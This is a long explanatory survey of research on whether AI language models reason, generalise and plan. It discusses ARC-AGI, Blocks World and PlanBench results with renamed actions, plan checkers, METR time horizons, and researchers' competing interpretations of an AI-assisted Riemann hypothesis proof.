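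It is harder to tell how much the models had practised. The foundation designed the secret games to have little overlap with the 25 public ones in how they work, and it tries to exclude systems built for the benchmark from its official leaderboard. But it can't inspect a company's training data, and between March and September a developer had time to generate many small games that come without instructions and train a model on them. Nothing published shows whether OpenAI did this.

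A contest entry's score can depend partly on its designer's preparation. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model, which ran offline on limited hardware. On the public leaderboards, it scored 87.22 for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 for ARC-AGI-3. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, it tests guesses about the rules with short series of actions and records in files which rules it has confirmed or ruled out. Its weights were not trained on the test games, so it learns new games as it plays. But Frieder designed the procedure for this kind of task, and one selected entry per contest used weights from further reinforcement learning, so the foundation would treat the system's score as partly a measure of Frieder's intelligence.

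CompressARC, one of the prize-winning systems that Chollet and colleagues describe, is at the other extreme. It has only 76,000 weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, yet it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. Contamination is impossible with this method, so the result is about as clean as evidence of generalisation gets. But nobody would call CompressARC generally intelligent, which suggests that the easier puzzles don't test for general intelligence. ARC Prize itself conceded in 2024 that a large fraction of ARC-AGI-1 tasks revealed little about it.

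The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* argues from the earlier versions that companies will optimise for any target with prestige and prize money attached until they reach it. This is plausible for ARC-AGI-1 and 2, which were public for years or many months, but it explains ARC-AGI-3 less completely. ARC Prize had expected that a model able to solve the games would still need many more actions than people. With the adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning effort needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's rules in a shorthand it invented as it played. Practice on other games could have taught it to explore well and take good notes, but it still had to work out each game's rules itself.

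The foundation doesn't consider Astra generally intelligent, because the games are small and closed, and the same action always has the same effect. Before any model did well on them, the foundation had already said that a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence.

### New combinations and harder problems

In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) argue that most tests of whether a model can combine parts in new ways are too easy. They say that in some tests the parts hardly affect one another, some test only longer sequences, and in others the question already names the actions and their order, so the model only has to carry them out.

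In the researchers' own test, TranSGrid, the model gets two 6-by-6 boards of digits and must find a series of actions that turns the first into the second. An action shifts or swaps whole rows or columns, or rotates a block of four cells. Actions overlap, so a later one can undo part of an earlier one. Several actions may leave only a few digits changed, in which case the model must infer a long series from a small difference. A program carries out the model's answer and accepts any series that produces the second board.

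Qi and colleagues trained seven small models on 30 million examples with up to nine actions, then tested them on two sets of new problems with up to 12 actions. One set came from the same generator as the training data. The other, TranSGrid proper, contained more combinations of actions that interfere with one another.

| Weights in the model | Ordinary new problems | TranSGrid | Hardest third of TranSGrid |
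|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 25.8% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| 11 million | 71.3% | 32.1% | 5.4% |
| 88 million | 79.6% | 55.3% | 15.8% |

The gap remained when the problems did not exceed the training problems in length, so length alone doesn't explain it. When the researchers reduced the interference, or gave the models all but the last action, scores returned to about the same level as on the ordinary problems. A benchmark with either simplification would have made these models look much better at combining what they know.

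The paper doesn't show whether leading models have the same weakness. The gap shrank from 39 percentage points to 24 as the models grew from 11 million weights to 88 million, and the largest commercial models are thousands of times bigger. The small models also had to output the actions directly, without writing down the board after each one, which a reasoning model could do in its chain of thought.

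ARC-AGI offers a rough test of how large models handle greater complexity, because its first two versions have the same format and differ mainly in how much each task requires. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, Reflection's Beam 1.0 falls from 74% on the first version to 23.5% on the second, Meta's Muse Spark Open falls from 89% to 57.5%, and GPT-6.2 falls only from 98.5% to 95.8%. By this measure, the weaker models have the problem that Samiei and colleagues describe, in which performance drops as solutions become more complex. The best models mostly no longer have it, although they may also have had the most practice.

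### An uneven profile

Models with similar scores on one test can score very differently on another. On ARC-AGI-2, which uses static puzzles, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9%. On ARC-AGI-3, where models have to learn games, ARC Prize lists them at 2.55% and 72.44%. The set-ups may have differed, but the gap is large enough to show that the puzzle scores didn't predict how well the models would learn a game.

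Chollet and colleagues explain such unevenness by arguing that a reasoning model can reliably do a task if its pre-training covered the necessary knowledge and if something can check its answers. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions, which would explain why models became so good at them first. They say human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in the same way.

The studies that Mondorf and Plank review show that people's reasoning also depends on the subject matter. A good lawyer, for example, may reason badly about a medical scan. The difference between people and models is probably one of degree, since people can often become competent in a new field from far fewer examples than models need.

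There is also less evidence for models' weaknesses than for their strengths, because tasks that can't be checked automatically are harder to test models on as well as harder to train them on. Scoring a business plan, for example, requires finding experts, paying them and dealing with their disagreements. AISI's interviewees named such tasks as a weakness, but that was in 2025.

### Narrow or broad generalisation

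On a narrow reading of this profile, a model generalises only to problems close to its training data, and developers have widened the range of problems that data covers. On a broad reading, training gives a model general problem-solving methods, which it uses poorly in fields where it has had little feedback.

György and colleagues describe a cycle that fits the narrow reading. Someone finds a type of problem that models get wrong, developers add data and retrain, and then someone finds another. György and colleagues doubt that the repairs are fundamental, because people have always later found new failures of the same kind. But a model with broad abilities and a small error rate would also keep producing new failures if enough people looked for them. It would be more informative to know whether the failures are getting harder to find, but nobody seems to have measured this.

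The results of autumn 2026 somewhat favour the broad reading. General-purpose models learned games whose designers had made them unlike the public ones, and models from the same companies proved theorems that nobody had proved before. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team sees a common set of abilities behind the games and the Riemann proof, including planning, memory and exploration. But a computer can recognise success in both games and mathematics, so a supporter of the narrow reading can say that developers have covered a very wide range of tasks, all of which can be checked.

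The narrow and broad readings lead to different predictions about transfer. If a developer trained a model further on mathematics alone, the narrow reading predicts little improvement in, say, legal argument, while the broad reading predicts a noticeable one. The predictions also differ on how many examples a model should need to become good in a field that is new to it. Developers could run both experiments, but an outsider with access only to the finished model can't.

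### Whether "out of distribution" still means anything

The mirage paper measures how far a test is from the training data by total variation distance. For a training distribution P and a test distribution Q, this is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of problems:

TV(P, Q) = max over all sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The paper proves that, for a loss between 0 and 1, the test error is at most the training error plus twice this distance, plus a small term for chance. For new pairs of operations the distance is 1, so the limit is at least 200%, which no system can exceed, good or bad. The theorem doesn't show that a model must fail on these pairs, because it gives only an upper limit on the error.

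Another problem with this measure is that it makes almost any specialised test of a language model out of distribution, so the term no longer separates familiar problems from new ones. Let A be the set of school mathematics questions. In a test of school mathematics, Q(A) is 1. In training data that cover most published text, P(A) is tiny, because nearly all of that text is about other subjects. The distance is therefore close to 1, even though the model may have seen millions of such questions.

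Measuring similarity to the training data would work better, but researchers have to decide which similarities count. For example, an ARC-AGI puzzle can have a new grid but use a rule that appears in many other puzzles, and a new proof may use only known techniques.

"Out of distribution" still has a clear meaning if the speaker names what the test is out of distribution from. The secret games in ARC-AGI-3 are out of distribution from the public games, which anyone can inspect. A question written last week is new relative to a model's cutoff date. A sum with 10,000 digits is almost certainly longer than any in the training data, though a model may fail it because small errors accumulate. Only the developer can check whether a test is out of distribution from all of a model's training data, by searching that data for the closest match to each test item.

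## How planning is tested

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a problem resembles a model's training data, but when actions have exact rules, a program can check whether a plan works regardless of where it came from. Most work that people want AI agents to plan has no such rules, so other researchers give agents realistic jobs and count how many they finish.

### A problem with three blocks

In Blocks World, a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. Suppose block C is on top of block A, and block B stands beside them. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it. The hand can hold only one block at a time and has four actions.

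| Action | Requirements | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y and clear; Y is no longer clear; the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear |

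The shortest valid plan has six actions.

| Step | Action | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | The hand holds C; A and B are clear |
| 2 | Put down C | All three blocks are on the table and clear |
| 3 | Pick up B | The hand holds B; A and C are clear |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B is on C; A and B are clear |
| 5 | Pick up A | The hand holds A; B is clear |
| 6 | Stack A on B | A is on B and B is on C, as required |

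A checking program starts with a list of facts, such as "C is on A" and "the hand is empty". For each action in the plan, it checks whether the list contains everything the action requires. If a requirement is missing, the plan is invalid, and the program reports which one. Otherwise, it removes the facts that the action makes false and adds those that it makes true. After the last action, it checks whether the list contains the goal.

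A solver might start with the first half of the goal, A on B. After putting C down, it picks up A, stacks it on B and then tries to pick up B. The program rejects this last action because B is no longer clear. It also rejects a plan that stops after step 4 because the tower is unfinished, even though every action is possible.

Checking a plan takes one pass through it, but finding one can take a long search. In Blocks World, three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements, five in 501 and ten in nearly 59 million. A planner can avoid the search by putting every block on the table, then building each tower from the bottom up. This always produces a valid plan, though it may be longer than necessary.

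### GPT-4 and the renamed problems

Kambhampati's group turned problems like this into a benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022). The prompt explains the actions, usually in plain English. Software then translates the model's answer into a formal plan, and a program named VAL checks it. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) first tried such problems on GPT-3 and other models of the time in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. The models produced valid plans in about 3% of cases.

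Valmeekam and colleagues later tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks. It solved 210 of them (35%), slightly more than the 30% that Kambhampati had first reported. Of 50 people who each tried one of these problems, 39 (78%) found a valid plan.

The researchers also renamed the actions and facts while keeping the rules the same. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reproduces a prompt in which "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome", "unstack" becomes "feast" and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The plan for our three blocks would now begin "feast C from A, succumb C, attack B". GPT-4 solved one of the 600 problems with these misleading names, and none when the names were random strings. When the prompt included an example that tracked the situation after every action, GPT-4 solved 54 (9%) of the problems with misleading names.

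### What renaming can show

Kambhampati wanted to know whether GPT-4 worked out its plans or recalled them. Texts about Blocks World use words such as "stack" and "unstack", so a system that retrieves similar examples should do badly if those words are replaced. New names make no difference to ordinary planning software, because it works from the rules. The idea comes from McDermott, who had proposed renaming UNDERSTAND to G0034. According to Valmeekam and colleagues, he introduced renamed problems to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to test whether the programs worked in any domain.

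Renaming may make the problems harder for people too. Someone who reads "stack" can picture the blocks and see that the bottom one can't be moved yet, but "overcome" doesn't bring blocks to mind and its usual meaning is misleading. Valmeekam and colleagues gave people only the ordinary version, so we don't know how far their 78% success rate would have fallen with renaming. Without that figure, a model's lower score on renamed problems can't show that it retrieves its plans, because it may be able to plan but keep confusing "succumb" with "overcome".

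GPT-4's drop from 210 solved problems to one is still hard to explain by confusion alone, because the prompt stated every rule and a patient person with paper could translate "harmony" back into "the hand is empty". GPT-4 evidently relied heavily on familiar words, whether to recall plans or to understand the rules.

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) renamed the terms in planning problems in stages. As the share of renamed terms rose from none to all, the share of a model's plans that were valid fell from 67.5% to 40%. The model wrote more impossible actions, but also more malformed ones. Part of the fall therefore reflects trouble writing the new terms correctly rather than a failure to plan.

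Reasoning models can partly make up for the loss of familiar words by writing more. The 2026 study *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* found that the open model QwQ-32B did exceptionally well on both versions of Blocks World. Its successful solutions to renamed problems typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens, far more than for ordinary ones, as one would expect if the model first had to work out what the strange words meant.

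### From o1 to the models of 2026

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of o1, was the first model to make real progress on the renamed problems. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested it on PlanBench and on harder problems of their own.

| Blocks World problems | GPT-4 (2023) | o1-preview (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, three to five blocks | 35% | 97.8% |
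| Renamed with misleading words | 0.2% | 52.8% |
| Renamed with random strings | 0% | 37.3% |
| Longer, at least 20 actions | Not tested | 23.6% |
| Unsolvable, correctly identified | Not tested | 27% |

The longer problems had six to 20 blocks and needed 20 to 40 actions. A constant error rate per action can't explain o1-preview's low score on them. The short problems needed at least two actions each, so a success rate of 97.8% means that o1-preview got at most about 1.1% of actions wrong. At that rate, it should have solved at least 64% of problems that needed 40 actions. Something about the longer problems made each action harder, as in Apple's Tower of Hanoi test.

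To make a problem unsolvable, the researchers added an impossible condition to the goal, for example that C must also be on A in our tower. In 54% of cases o1-preview wrote a full plan anyway, and in another 19% it returned an empty plan without explanation. With random names, it identified only 16% of the unsolvable problems and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Any test of this ability needs both rates, because a model that always answered "impossible" would identify every unsolvable problem.

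The paper, which Kambhampati co-wrote, partly revised his view. It described earlier models as more or less approximate retrievers, but o1 as apparently trained to be "an approximate reasoner". It also reported that Fast Downward, a free planning program, solved all 600 ordinary problems in an average of 0.12 seconds each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds.

Language models' results have since come much closer to those of planning software. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, later updated with models from 2026) tested models on 360 newly generated problems in eight domains. Its Blocks World problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. The models had no tools and one attempt at each problem, and VAL checked every plan.

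| System | Ordinary problems solved | Renamed problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planning program | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 problems is too small to show that it is the better planner. The result also depends on the resources allowed. The planning programs had 30 minutes on one processor core for each problem, while the models ran on large clusters and used far more energy. Still, some models wrote valid plans with hundreds of actions, including one by GPT-5 with 1,729.

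The second version replaced all the meaningful names with random ones, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's chain of thought shows that it still identified four of the eight domains, including Blocks World, from their structure. It may therefore have drawn on known solutions, but recall doesn't seem to explain its score. Compared with the ordinary version, it solved seven fewer problems across the four domains it identified, and also seven fewer across the other four.

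Other current models appear to do much worse. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 97% for Gemini 3 Flash and only 33% for GPT-5.4 on 50 renamed Blocks World problems from PlanBench. But a language model marked these answers by comparing them with a reference plan. Because a problem can have several valid plans, this marking is less trustworthy than VAL's.

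Finding the shortest plan remains difficult. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) asked seven models in October 2026 for the shortest solutions to 320 puzzles in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four board. Each model tried every puzzle three times without tools. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved the puzzle every time, but only 27%, 24% and 10% of their solutions, respectively, were as short as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved 56%.

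Cheng and Ling score each model by multiplying three numbers:

score = R × Q × E.

R is the share of plans that contain only legal moves, Q is the share of those that reach the goal, and E is the average ratio of the shortest possible length to the actual length among the successful plans. GPT-5.6 Sol's score is 0.983 × 0.850 × 0.558 ≈ 0.47. Sol rarely made illegal moves, but it sometimes missed the goal, and its successful plans were usually much longer than necessary. Astra scored 0.83, losing points only for length. On harder puzzles that needed 50 or 60 moves, Astra still always succeeded, but it used an average of 71 more moves than necessary.

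These puzzles are easier than they look because Cheng and Ling chose only those that can be solved with moves that each bring a tile closer to its place. Many planning problems require temporarily moving away from the goal.

At the end of 2026, the best models write valid plans about as often as good planning software, even when the names in the problem are meaningless. They are worse at finding the shortest plan, and they can't guarantee that a plan is valid. There seem to be no published results for these models on unsolvable problems. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) found that models identified fewer than 10% of such problems, but it tested only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and smaller versions of these, none of them reasoning models.

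### A model with a plan checker

Kambhampati's group has long proposed pairing a model with a checker, an arrangement the group calls LLM-Modulo. The model writes a plan, and a program such as VAL checks it and reports any errors. If the plan fails, the model tries again until a plan passes or the attempts run out. The user sees only plans that passed, so every plan shown is valid if the checker has the right rules.

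Valmeekam and colleagues tried this in 2023 on 50 Blocks World problems that GPT-4 had failed. GPT-4 solved 41 of them with up to 15 rounds of feedback, but only five of 50 renamed problems. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues report that the same kind of help raised o1-preview's score on the longer problems from 24% to 98% within seven rounds, and raised the cost from $52 to $139.

Using a separate program as the checker matters. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues instead had a second copy of the same model review each action. Impossible actions ended 66% of attempts with this reviewer and 67% without it.

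The model must contribute most of what makes the final plan work, because the checker can't propose anything and would be little help to a bad proposer. Even with only two possible actions at each of 20 steps, there would be about a million sequences, so a random proposer would almost certainly fail in all ten attempts.

The checker certifies the result and also selects among the model's attempts. If o1-preview had an independent 24% chance of solving each long problem on every attempt, seven attempts would solve about 85% of them, even with only yes-or-no feedback. Repetition alone would help less than this because the problems differ in difficulty. The rise to 98% suggests that the detailed feedback also helped, but confirming this would require an experiment with yes-or-no feedback.

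In other arrangements, the second program does much more of the work.

| Arrangement | The model's part | The other program's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | Writes and revises the plan | Finds the errors | o1-preview rises from 24% to 98% on long problems |
| Repair program | Writes a draft | Turns the draft into a valid plan | GPT-4's drafts cut the program's search from 15.8 steps to 8.9 |
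| Planner | Describes the problem in a formal language | Finds the plan | GPT-5.4 rises from 33% to 100% on renamed problems |

In the last arrangement, which La Malfa and colleagues used, the planning program finds the sequence of actions. GPT-5.4's score of 100% therefore shows that it can translate a problem accurately, not that it can plan. When a model is paired with a checker, the fairest description is that the whole system plans by trial and error, and the model proposes the plans to try. Kambhampati similarly says that when people keep prompting a model until its plan looks right, they deserve the credit if they know what a right answer looks like.

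### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an agent can complete. The length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

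P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β).

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and β determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that probability is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. For any other success rate *p*, the horizon is *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β), according to a METR note from March 2026.

A model can have a long 50% horizon and still be unreliable. If *h* is 40 hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is ten hours and the 99% horizon is 24 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks.

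A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks as long as its 50% horizon, rather than being about 50% on each one. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizons have grown quickly. The blog emptysqua.re gives two seconds for GPT-2 (2019), 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) and nearly two hours for o3 (2025). It also reports that METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

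Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can complete now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

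The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual values. In METR's January 2026 set of 228 tasks, 31 were at least eight hours long, and METR had timed people on only five of those. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

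Equal ratios don't represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### The Remote Labor Index

METR's tasks are self-contained, and most have a clear criterion for success. The benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) is closer to ordinary work. It gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often evaluators consider the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and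 GPT-6 Astra.

Such scores depend on more than planning. An agent also needs tools, which come from a scaffold that METR chooses for each model after some trials. It needs memory to keep track of what it has done, and skill in the field, since an agent with a good plan for a website still can't build it if it can't write the code.

Correcting errors may matter most. If an agent that makes errors in 1% of steps learns to notice and fix nine out of ten of them, its chance of getting through 100 steps rises from about 37% to about 90% with the same plan. Rising scores on long tasks are therefore weak evidence of better planning. Neither the time horizon nor the index shows how much each ability contributed to the rise.

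### What each kind of test leaves out

Formal tests give the model the requirements and effects of every action, so they measure only whether it can combine the actions into a plan. They also don't include surprises or unclear goals. A freelancer, by contrast, may have to find out what the client wants and decide what to leave out, and may discover halfway through that a file is missing.

Practical tests include these difficulties but usually score only the outcome. An agent can delete an important file, restore it and still get full marks. When it fails, the score doesn't show whether the plan was bad or the agent couldn't use the software.

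Practical tests also favour work whose results are easy to judge. METR's November update added some tasks that require judgement, such as designing new tests for AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Deciding what is worth doing is arguably part of planning, and Blocks World can't test it because its problems always specify the goal.

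Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues combined the two approaches. They had models either write a complete plan or act step by step, with the option of checking the current situation at any time. Acting can't be harder in this set-up, because an agent could write the whole plan first and then carry it out. Yet the best result fell from 78% with complete plans to 40% with step-by-step action. The agents checked the situation before only 7% of their actions, and one impossible action ended the attempt. In most practical tests, they would have received an error message and carried on.

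Researchers who trust formal tests and those who trust practical ones therefore disagree partly about whether mistakes count. The first group holds that a plan with one impossible action is not a plan, and that an agent that makes a mistake and recovers has only shown that its environment allows recovery. The second group replies that people rarely write flawless plans either, and that much of planning is noticing problems and changing course. The formal standard suits a hospital moving patients between wards, where a mistake can do harm before anyone notices. The practical standard is more useful for a programmer who can undo every change.

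Neither kind of test always favours the sceptics. In 2025 GPT-5 solved 205 of Corrêa and colleagues' formal problems, one more than the planning program LAMA, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed only one freelance project in 40. A reader that year could have had good reason to believe or to doubt that models could plan, depending on which results they looked at.

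## Why researchers draw different conclusions from the same results

Researchers can agree on every test score and still disagree about whether models reason, generalise or plan, because they want to know different things. The four researchers whose views Quanta Magazine reported in July 2026 contradict one another less than they seem to.

### Four positions

Kambhampati thinks of a language model as a vast, unreliable memory. As he described it in 2024, a model reconstructs a continuation word by word and mixes pieces of different texts along the way. Unlike a database, it isn't guaranteed to reproduce a text exactly, even one from its training data. He calls this approximate retrieval and thinks it explains both the models' apparent creativity and their false statements. He therefore expects models to produce new answers, so novelty alone isn't evidence against his view. In 2026 he placed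 the models "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching.

Bubeck says of language models that it is "more interesting and more productive to talk about what they can do" than to object to how they do it. He wants models that speed up research, and a correct proof is enough for that. But he also says that the model reasons like a human, which is a claim about process that correct proofs alone can't support.

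Mitchell wants models to give "the right answer for the right reason", so that people can trust them even when their answers can't be checked. She thinks the reason matters more for some uses than others. For example, AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, relies on statistical associations that nobody understands, but she accepts that they seem to work. On Quanta Magazine's podcast in August, she called AI an "alien intelligence" and argued that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring its cognition. She suggests adapting the methods psychologists use on babies and animals.

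Tal Linzen, who works at New York University and Google, wants a system to "apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. A pocket calculator meets this standard for addition, but GPT-5.2 failed to meet it in Checker Jumping, even when its prompt included the winning strategy.

Kambhampati and Mitchell both reject Bubeck's claim about human-like reasoning, but the four researchers' other views don't contradict each other. Someone could believe that models mostly retrieve, that their proofs are still valuable, and that a hospital shouldn't rely on them unchecked. The four made these statements before the Riemann proof and may have changed their minds since.

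### Whether one failure or one success is enough

Researchers disagree about whether a model has a general ability that it uses imperfectly. A single counterexample can't settle this. It could refute the claim that a model can always do something or that it never can, but hardly anyone makes either claim. How much a result counts as evidence for or against a general ability depends on how hard the problem was.

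Suppose we don't know whether a model reasons or retrieves. The percentages in this table are invented, and the odds are one model's chance of the result divided by the other's.

| Problem | A reasoner solves it | A retriever solves it | A success favours | A failure favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, but in unfamiliar words | 95% | 40% | Reasoning, 2.4 to 1 | Retrieval, 12 to 1 |
| Famous and unsolved | 1% | 0.001% | Reasoning, 1,000 to 1 | Retrieval, 1.01 to 1 |

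So sceptics have good reason to collect failures on easy problems, and believers have good reason to collect successes on hard ones.

Both sides select what they publish, though, and this weakens the sceptics' evidence more. If someone tries 50 easy problems and reports only that the model failed at least one, we learn almost nothing, because the reasoner would fail at least one 92% of the time. A success selected from 1,000 open problems would still be informative, because the retriever would have only a 1% chance of solving any, while the reasoner would almost certainly solve some.

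The weak point in the believers' case is the assumption that retrieval would solve only 0.001% of open problems. If retrieval can combine known techniques as freely as Kambhampati allows, it might solve 0.5% of them, and a success would then favour reasoning over retrieval by only 2 to 1. Nobody has an independent estimate of this rate, so people choose one based on what they already think of retrieval.

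Believers sometimes also assume that a system that solves a hard problem can solve the easy ones. This is reasonable to assume about a mathematician, but György and colleagues' examples show that the assumption has been unreliable for models.

### Whether old failures carry over to new models

Bubeck attributes Apple's results to a training quirk in obsolete models. If he is right, newer models may not fail in the same way. A failure caused by something all transformers share, such as a fixed number of layers, is more likely to persist, although developers may work around it, as they did by having models write out their steps.

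Kambhampati argues that reasoning models are just language models with more specific training: "There is no extra magic." This is some reason to expect old and new models to work by the same mechanism, but not to have the same limits. GPT-4 failed almost every renamed planning problem, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of a much harder set.

Believers can't reasonably dismiss every failure as the fault of an outdated model, however, because nobody can test a claim that always refers to the next model. Bubeck's claim is testable, since he names GPT-5.5 as the first model without the problem. Sceptics can't easily run experiments on how the newest models produce their answers, because companies keep the models' inner workings secret.

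Successes don't automatically carry over from one model to another either. A proof by a company's best unreleased model is little evidence about the abilities of the small, cheap model that a hospital has bought.

### Whether tools and human help count

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude. Two days later the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the news "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AI had done it alone. Alpöge had guided the work for months. He and Claude also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people had built over years. Marcus points out that medicine and business have nothing comparable.

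Alpöge's own account supports the point about guidance. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he began with an easier version of the problem, then steered the work towards a setting where he might be able to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

Sceptics often compare a model that gets human help to Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was picking up unconscious signals from the person asking. In 2024 Kambhampati argued that people who keep prompting a model until its answer looks right play the same role as the horse's questioner. The comparison fits a puzzle whose solution the person knows, but it fits the Riemann hypothesis case badly, because Alpöge had no answer to give away. He could recognise a promising direction, which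 is a real contribution but a different one from signalling a known answer.

The mathlib library supplies known theorems, much as a textbook would, and the Lean software rejects faulty steps. Their help counts if the claim is about the whole system, but a claim about the model alone needs results obtained without them. According to Bubeck, the unit distance proof is such a result. Marcus may be right that no current AI could have proved the Riemann hypothesis on its own, but AI has settled other famous problems, such as the invariant subspace problem, with much less help.

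Marcus also compares the proof to IBM's computer Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which he describes as brute force that didn't generalise to much else. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude models also write software and complete freelance projects, so the comparison works better as a warning that an impressive feat in one field may not transfer to others. Williams also takes this possibility seriously, and imagines models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

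The proof is about 60,000 pages long, not the 250,000 that Marcus cites as a sign that it is "hardly elegant". Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called the larger figure a joke. Alpöge also said that he had made the proof long on purpose and that most of it was probably unnecessary, so its length is weak evidence about how Claude works.

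### Who is moving the standard

Believers accuse sceptics of setting a harder test once a model passes the first. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), makes fun of the phrase "stochastic parrots", which critics of language models have used since 2021. So many readers took the title at face value that Aaronson added a note explaining the irony.

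The charge is easiest to make against De Toffoli and Duede, who argue in their article that the Riemann proof is not a proof because it gives people no insight. They published this definition of proof after the result, and their publisher calls it "radical" and "new" in the introduction. In their defence, some philosophers made a similar complaint long before language models existed, about the 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem.

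A new test doesn't always change the standard. If a learner passes a driving test by memorising the route, the examiner can pick another route without changing what it means to be able to drive. It is fairer to ask whether the sceptic named the requirement before seeing the result. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help more in mathematics than elsewhere, so he had that objection before November.

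Kambhampati used renamed problems as a test from early on, and when o1-preview did better on them, he co-wrote a paper that called it an approximate reasoner. But in 2024 he argued that training a model further on planning problems would merely convert planning into retrieval, even if the plans improved. That argument is consistent, but it means that no test that looks only at answers could show that a model trained this way can plan.

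Sceptics in turn accuse believers of lowering the standard. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that people claim abilities for models in the hope that the claims will eventually come true, and added, "That's not science. That is investment." Believers can reply that their examples have become much harder, from school mathematics to the Riemann hypothesis. They can also say that asking whether models are useful doesn't lower the standard for reasoning, because it is a separate question. The second reply works only if they keep the two questions separate, which Bubeck doesn't always do.

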